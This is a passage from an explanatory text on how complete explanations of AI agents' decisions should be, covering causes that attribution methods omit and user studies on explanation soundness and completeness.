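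Averaging the values does not summarise the whole policy either. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to the probability of an action average exactly zero over all the states the agent visits. The positive and negative contributions cancel out, however much the feature influences individual decisions.

### Causes that never reach the explanation

The survey boats' missing state variable was a cause that nobody had listed as a feature. An explanation can leave out other things even when every sensor reading is available.

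Modules can interact to produce behaviour that no single module is designed to produce. Suppose a delivery robot has a route planner that avoids corridors where it has recently been slow, and a safety module that slows it down near people. Together they make the robot avoid the canteen corridor at lunchtime, although the planner has no rule about people. The explanation "That corridor has been slow" is accurate for the planner, but a manager who read it would probably look for an obstruction. The explanation would have to cover both modules to show that the robot had slowed itself down.

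Dividing credit among the features of the current state also leaves out what the agent remembers. In a simplified version of the code-breaking game Mastermind that Beechey and colleagues studied, an agent's second guess depended mainly on the clue to its first. The Shapley values could show this because old clues stay on the board as part of the current state. If the agent had to remember the clue instead, the calculation would divide the credit among whatever was still visible. Similarly, if a ferry stopped for a boat that it had detected two minutes earlier but that was now hidden behind a pier, the explanation would be based on the ferry's current speed and the empty water ahead.

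An explanation by parts can also leave out what the agent plans to do later. A decision path contains only the tests behind the current action, but the Sokoban agents described earlier held their intended routes in their activations. A list of the board squares that influenced one push would not show that the agent was making room for another box ten moves later.

An agent may also pursue several goals at once. Suppose the vacuum cleaner takes the back corridor because it is slightly dustier, slightly closer to the dock and slightly quieter, and none of these advantages would have been enough alone. An explanation that mentions only the dust implies that cleaning the corridor would change the route, which might be true, but also that noise is irrelevant. Minimal sufficient explanations avoid part of this problem by including enough advantages to outweigh the disadvantages, but they deliberately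 omit any other advantages. Montese's potential intention separates what an agent favours from what it can achieve, but only for one desire at a time.

Finally, the explanation's vocabulary may be too coarse. If the ferry's network responds to obstacles within 12 metres and the record uses "near" for anything within 20, "it stopped because an obstacle was near" can be true every time the ferry stops. But a passenger who relies on it will wrongly expect the ferry to stop for an obstacle 15 metres away. More precise words would help only if someone knew that the agent treats these distances differently.

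### How complete should an explanation be?

Adding all the missing causes could make an explanation too long to use. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested this trade-off with a music recommender. They varied an explanation's *soundness* (how truthfully each part describes the system) separately from its *completeness* (how much of the system it describes).

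The recommender chose artists by finding people with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees. To vary soundness, the researchers explained the song choice with examples of the real trees, a single tree trained to imitate them, or a tree that tested only one feature. To vary completeness, they showed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners and added or left out other information, such as a flow chart of the whole process.

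Seventeen people without a computing background listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had picked each one. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Most trust in the explanations |
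| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Low perceived benefit for the effort |
| High | Low | Among the worst | High perceived cost |
| Low | High | Second-highest average | Best balance of benefit and cost, but the three lowest trust ratings |

The two groups with highly complete explanations correctly named an average of 5.5 features that the system used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups. They also named fewer features that it did not use (4.6 versus 6.3). The researchers had instead expected the medium version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Soundness by itself was less helpful. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 versus 3.3 times on average), and seemed to focus on the trees and give less attention to the flow chart.

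These results are suggestive at best. Each group had four or five people, and the researchers describe the study as qualitative. They tested only four of the nine combinations of soundness and completeness, which makes the two effects hard to separate. People who had seen the flow chart also had more correct facts to repeat. The score measured what participants could say about the recommender, and the researchers did not ask them to predict which songs it would choose next. The study supports causal completeness as a way to improve people's descriptions of a system, but it did not test predictive completeness.

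The case for shorter explanations comes largely from research on how people explain things to one another. Tim Miller argues in a 2019 review of this work that people rarely want all the causes of an event. They select one or two that fit the question, usually by comparing what happened with what they had expected. In Winikoff's survey, people trusted agents more after contrastive answers than after full ones, which gives Miller's argument some support.

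The two positions can be reconciled. Kulesza's participants spent up to two hours learning how a system worked, while a passenger who asks why the ferry has stopped wants an answer to one question. A short answer suits the passenger, as long as they can ask further questions. Miller also describes explanation as a conversation, in which the listener can ask for whatever the first answer left out.

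*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) builds on this idea with a system that lets users search recordings of an agent. A user might ask for clips in which a self-driving car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, then narrow the search to cases where it stays behind another car throughout. The driving version allows 30,000 queries. In a study, participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this system than with a fixed summary of its behaviour. They could also test their own ideas about what the agent was doing. However, an expert chose the terms in the menus, so the vocabulary can still be too coarse, and the clips show what the agent did but not why.

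Another option is to give the details in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment on explanations of the data used to train AI systems. People who could open further details at their own pace took in significantly more information than those who saw only a summary, but reported a similar mental load. Showing all the details at once did not consistently improve participants' criticisms of the data. Participants found summaries more comfortable, which is a reason not to judge an explanation's completeness by which version users prefer.

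Designers can also state what an explanation omits. For the ferry, a program might write: "It stopped because an obstacle was near and its speed was high. Both were necessary. This answer is based only on the current sensor readings, not earlier ones." The second sentence distinguishes the ferry from the tug, and the third is a warning about the boat behind the pier. Such warnings may need to be prominent. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, every participant had a full list of the recommender's inputs, yet all of them at some point assumed that it used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

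Although a program can't name a variable that nobody recorded, it can warn users about situations where its surrogate's output often differs from the agent's.
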